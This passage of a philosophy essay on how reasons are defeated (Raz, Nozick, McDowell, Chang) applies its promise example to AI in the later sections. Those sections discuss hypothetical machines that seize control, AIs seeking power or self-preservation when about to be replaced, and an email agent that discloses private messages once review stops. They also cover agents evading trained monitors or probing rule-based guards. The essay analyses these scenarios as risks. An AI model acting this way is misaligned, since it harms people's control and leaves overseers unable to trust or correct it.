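Many philosophers reject another assumption behind the challenge, that a reason can lose only to something heavier. In *Defeaters and Practical Knowledge*, Bagnoli uses "defeater" for a normative claim that blocks, silences, undercuts or undermines the force of other such claims when someone deliberates. She warns that saying a claim can be defeated identifies a problem more than it solves one, so it matters how the defeat is supposed to happen.

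Joseph Raz gave one of the best-known accounts. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains it with the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. The promise gives her an ordinary reason to go and also an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to be guided by certain other reasons. She shouldn't break the promise because she is a bit tired, or because her neighbour is having a delicious brunch. These are still good reasons to stay away, and the promise neither cancels nor outweighs them. The exclusionary reason wins, though "not on strength", because it is a reason for her not to act on them.

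Heuer thinks something other than strength makes obligations special. Breaking a small promise may be trivial, and some reasons that aren't obligations are very weighty. Such reasons can also override an obligation. If an elderly relative urgently needs help, Heuer may miss a lunch she is obligated to attend, even if she has no obligation to help.

Excluded reasons keep their force in other ways. In an example of Raz's, a parent promises to choose a school by considering only the child's interests, and the best school is expensive and far away. The parent ought to choose it, but the fees and the long commute are still burdens. If the cheap local school had been the best one, the parent would have been lucky, which would be hard to explain if the promise had cancelled those burdens. Heuer adds that reasons are excluded only as grounds for breaking a promise. If Ruth keeps her promise by going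 up the hill because she enjoys the view, she has done nothing wrong, even though enjoying a different view wouldn't have been an acceptable reason to stay away.

So the money can keep its full weight of 10 even if Ruth shouldn't act on it. If Raz is right, a defender of the promise doesn't have to find a number above 10, but does have to say which reasons the promise excludes. It probably excludes money for the organ but not an urgent call for help. The critic who asked where weight comes from can now ask what sets that boundary. Heuer takes the question seriously, because Raz also held that all reasons depend on value, and it isn't obvious how a reason to ignore something valuable fits with that. Daniel Whiting rejects reasons about reasons altogether, and Noam Gur denies that it is reasonable to exclude a valid reason completely.

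Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as side constraints, which limit what someone may do in pursuit of her goals but aren't themselves among those goals. For example, Ruth might be able to prevent two other people from breaking promises by breaking her own. If each broken promise counts as −20, she should break hers, because that leaves things 20 better overall. If her promise is a side constraint, she should keep it even though the other two will be broken.

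Nozick was mainly concerned with things like violence and theft, and he based the constraints on the Kantian idea that people are ends and not merely means. Korsgaard tries to derive that idea from agency, but if her argument fails, the constraint needs another basis. Nozick also largely set aside whether someone may violate a constraint to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Suppose Ruth may break a promise for any gain above 500. The promise then works quite differently from a weight of 20 when gains are small, but the limit of 500 still needs an explanation.

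John McDowell went further in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978). Suppose Ruth finds Tomasz trapped under a fallen tree and could gain 10 by leaving him there. On McDowell's view, a virtuous person would see that the money is no reason at all to leave him, rather than a reason outweighed by the value of his life. In McDowell's term, the need to help him "silences" it. Someone who felt tempted by the money and resisted might also help him, but she wouldn't see the situation as a virtuous person does.

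Silencing fits the fallen tree better than the beetle traps. If Ruth misses the donor to set traps, she loses something worth having and could reasonably regret it. McDowell also didn't think anyone could prove a virtuous person's view of the situation to someone who lacked it, so his account gives little help to a constitutivist, who wants an argument that would bind any agent.

These accounts show that something can defeat a reason without outweighing it. The critic would have to claim that only something with authority can defeat the reason to gain resources. The critic would then no longer be demanding proof of enough weight, but could still ask where the authority comes from.

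### Comparing things without a theory of weight

People could tell that one stone was heavier than another long before anyone had a theory of gravity. They may likewise be able to judge that one reason outweighs another without a theory of what gives reasons their weight. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends such comparisons in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), using the example of creativity in different arts. It may be hard to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, but he was clearly more creative than a hopelessly bad sculptor, and we can know this without a formula for converting musical creativity into sculptural creativity.

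Similarly, we can know that Tomasz's life matters more than a few pounds for the organ, even if no theory explains how much weight either has. We can have good grounds for believing a comparison without knowing what makes it true. If that is right, the challenge is too demanding in ruling out "something outweighs it" as an answer until someone has found the source of the weight.

This works best when one side matters far more than the other. In closer cases, Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", which means they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose Ruth can't say whether it would be better to keep her promise or to break it for a gain of 10. If the two options were equal, raising the gain to 11 would make breaking it better. If she still can't say at 11, they weren't equal. Other philosophers think the comparison in such cases is merely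 vague, or that the options can't be compared. On any of these views, giving the promise a single number would be more precise than the case allows.

Chang's argument is a good defence for someone who already recognises that Tomasz's life matters, but it is weaker against an agent that doesn't. The arsonist could accept that comparisons are possible without a theory and still deny that the congregation counts for anything. To show that he has a reason to spare them, we need to know more than how people rank considerations they already accept.

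### How much the money weighs

The gain of 10 also needs explaining, because it is the organ's weight of 100 multiplied by a 0.1 increase in the chance that it plays, and nothing so far has explained the 100. If a consideration has no weight until somebody explains that weight, then the money has no weight either, and the promise has nothing to outweigh. If Ruth may assume that the organ matters, it is hard to see why she may not assume that the promise matters too.

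*Normative metaphysics for accountants* distinguishes load-bearing reasons, which add separate weight to an option, from derivative reasons, which don't. The usefulness of the money seems to be derivative, because its weight for Ruth comes entirely from the organ and her other ends. So the pressure toward resources doesn't seem better grounded just because they help with so many goals.

Deriving the reason from agency wouldn't settle its weight either. If every agent had a constitutive aim of gaining resources, Katsafanas's complaint about scraps of self-understanding would apply to that aim too, because an agent could have it and be content with very little. A constitutivist would need a further argument to show that the reason was strong, just as she would for the promise.

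This is the best reply to the challenge when the challenge is read as an argument about what agents ought to do, because it removes the presumption that resources outweigh any consideration not proved to be heavier. It doesn't show that the promise outweighs the resources, or that any particular agent will keep the promise.

### When the gain grows to 1,000

Suppose the donor offers to pay for a children's hospital instead. Ruth has a reason with a weight of 10,000 to get it built, and his money would raise its chance by 0.1, so the gain is now worth 1,000. What she should do depends on how her promise opposes it:

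| How the promise counts | Gain of 10 | Gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| weight of 5 | break it | break it |
| weight of 20 | keep it | break it |
| side constraint that gives way above 500 | keep it | break it |
| side constraint with no exceptions | keep it | keep it |
| excludes money for the organ but not for a hospital | keep it | break it, unless the promise weighs more than 1,000 |

Most people would want her to break it. A day of setting traps shouldn't stand in the way of a hospital, so a weight isn't faulty just because a large enough gain can overcome it. The danger comes from considerations that ought to withstand much larger gains.

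In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad names two ways an AI system might protect humanity's control over its own future too little. In catastrophic underweighting, the system assigns significantly less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than would be desirable. In rapid swamping, it values other goals so highly that the progress it could feasibly make on them would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering people.

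Imagine two machines that calculate digits of pi and value each digit at 0.001. Suppose the right weight to put on people keeping control is 1,000,000. The first machine catastrophically underweights it at 500, so it takes over to calculate another million digits, which are worth 1,000 to it. The second machine gives it the full 1,000,000, but taking over would let it calculate ten billion more digits, worth 10,000,000. It also takes over, because the value it puts on those digits swamps its concern for people.

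The machine that underweights human control needs a higher number for it. Doubling the number for the other machine would raise it only to 2,000,000, still far below the 10,000,000 that machine could gain. Limiting the total value of pi's digits would do more good. If only the next hundred million digits had any value, the machine could gain at most 100,000, and it would leave people in control.

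The word "desirable" in Thorstad's account of underweighting implies that some weights are better than others, which raises the question of justification again. But we probably don't need a full theory to use the word. Anyone who can see that a life matters more than a few pounds can see that a million digits of pi aren't worth humanity's future, even if they can't defend a figure of 1,000,000 over 3,000,000. Swamping is harder to notice in advance, because someone could find the machine's weight on people quite generous and forget to ask how much pi the machine could calculate.

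Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that AI systems will go wrong to either of these degrees. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a similar doubt in replying to Rory Svarc, a critic of their work on how humanity might survive AI. As they describe his objection, AIs could want power without wanting it strongly enough to cause human extinction. States seek power too, but they don't obliterate every competitor, perhaps partly because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

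Cappelen and colleagues have some sympathy with this. But they point out that peace between states also depends on each being able to hurt the other, which requires roughly comparable power. If an AI were vastly stronger than humanity, its modest concern for people would have to be enough to restrain it, because it would have no reason to fear them.

They add that bad treatment could make an AI's desire for power more dangerous. People might constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better models, take what they produce, and frustrate most of their goals. Suppose an AI counts the harm that seizing power would do to people as a loss of 20. If people leave it alone to pursue its goals, it might gain only 10 from seizing power, so it wouldn't try. If they are about to scrap it, it might gain 1,000, which outweighs the 20 even though it cares about people as much as before.

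Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. With invented figures of 50%, 40% and 30%, the combined probability would be 6%. A few percentage points would be enough for their argument, because they treat convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that people will manage to give powerful AIs the right goals. Their approach also suggests that how people treat an AI could matter as much as the weight the AI gives to people.

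### Norms with a price

The machines discussed so far have had weights that somebody could write down. Engineers mostly train AI systems by scoring what they do. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that this turns norms into prices. A system that loses reward whenever its trainers catch it disclosing private messages learns that disclosure carries a penalty if anyone notices.

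Suppose a disclosure would gain the system 10, and it expects to lose 20 if someone notices. It will refrain only if it thinks the chance of being noticed is above 50%. If the gain is 1,000, a loss of 20 never deters it. Raising the loss to 2,000 restores the 50% threshold, so a larger loss can offset a larger gain, but the system's decision still depends on how likely it thinks it is to be noticed.

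Baum and colleagues also think that training loses the relations between norms that Raz and McDowell tried to describe. They call this "flattening". Whether one consideration outweighs, defeats or silences another is a qualitative matter that depends on the context, but in their view a single trained function records only how strongly each one counts. For example, a system might decline a gain of 10 because a promise excludes it, or because the promise has a weight of 20. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases until someone offered it 1,000, and by then it may be operating unsupervised.

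A large network could learn to keep promises however much it would gain by breaking them, and to make exceptions only in emergencies, so it seems too strong to say that a trained function can hold only magnitudes. Baum and colleagues allow that something inside a network might come to track a norm. Their more convincing point is that training gives us no way to confirm it. They compare two email agents. One never discloses private messages. The other discloses none while people review its traffic, but forwards a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. If both behave identically whenever anyone scores them, they get the same score, so training provides no basis for selecting the agent that people wanted.

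Secret tests don't solve this problem, because a test that looks like unwatched work still produces a score. A written rule doesn't solve it either, because the agent might treat the rule as authoritative or as a clue to what its trainers reward, and its scored behaviour could be the same either way. Baum and colleagues don't claim that training will usually produce the agent that cheats. Which agent it produces depends on tendencies in the system and the training method that researchers don't yet understand well. They also doubt that Gauthier's case for being reliable would help, since people can't tell the agent's disposition from its scores and the agent loses nothing it cares about when people replace it.

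For the most serious prohibitions, Baum and colleagues would therefore add a separate layer of software, with fixed rules that people can inspect, to block violations whatever reward the agent expected. The mail program might refuse to send any message marked private, for instance. The agent's estimate of whether anyone was watching would then make no difference. They warn against using another trained model as the guard, because the agent could learn to predict and evade it. They also accept that some norms, such as those against misleading people with technically true statements, are too open-ended for fixed rules and will still need human oversight.

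This resembles a side constraint, except that a person under a side constraint can violate it and has a reason not to, whereas an agent that can't send the message doesn't need a reason. That makes the proposal attractive as engineering, since nobody has to work out the weight of privacy or get the agent to care about it. But someone still has to decide which actions to block and justify that decision. The size of the gain also still matters. Baum and colleagues expect agents to probe the places where the software has to interpret what is going on, and an agent that could gain 1,000 by finding a gap has more to gain from looking than one that could gain 10.
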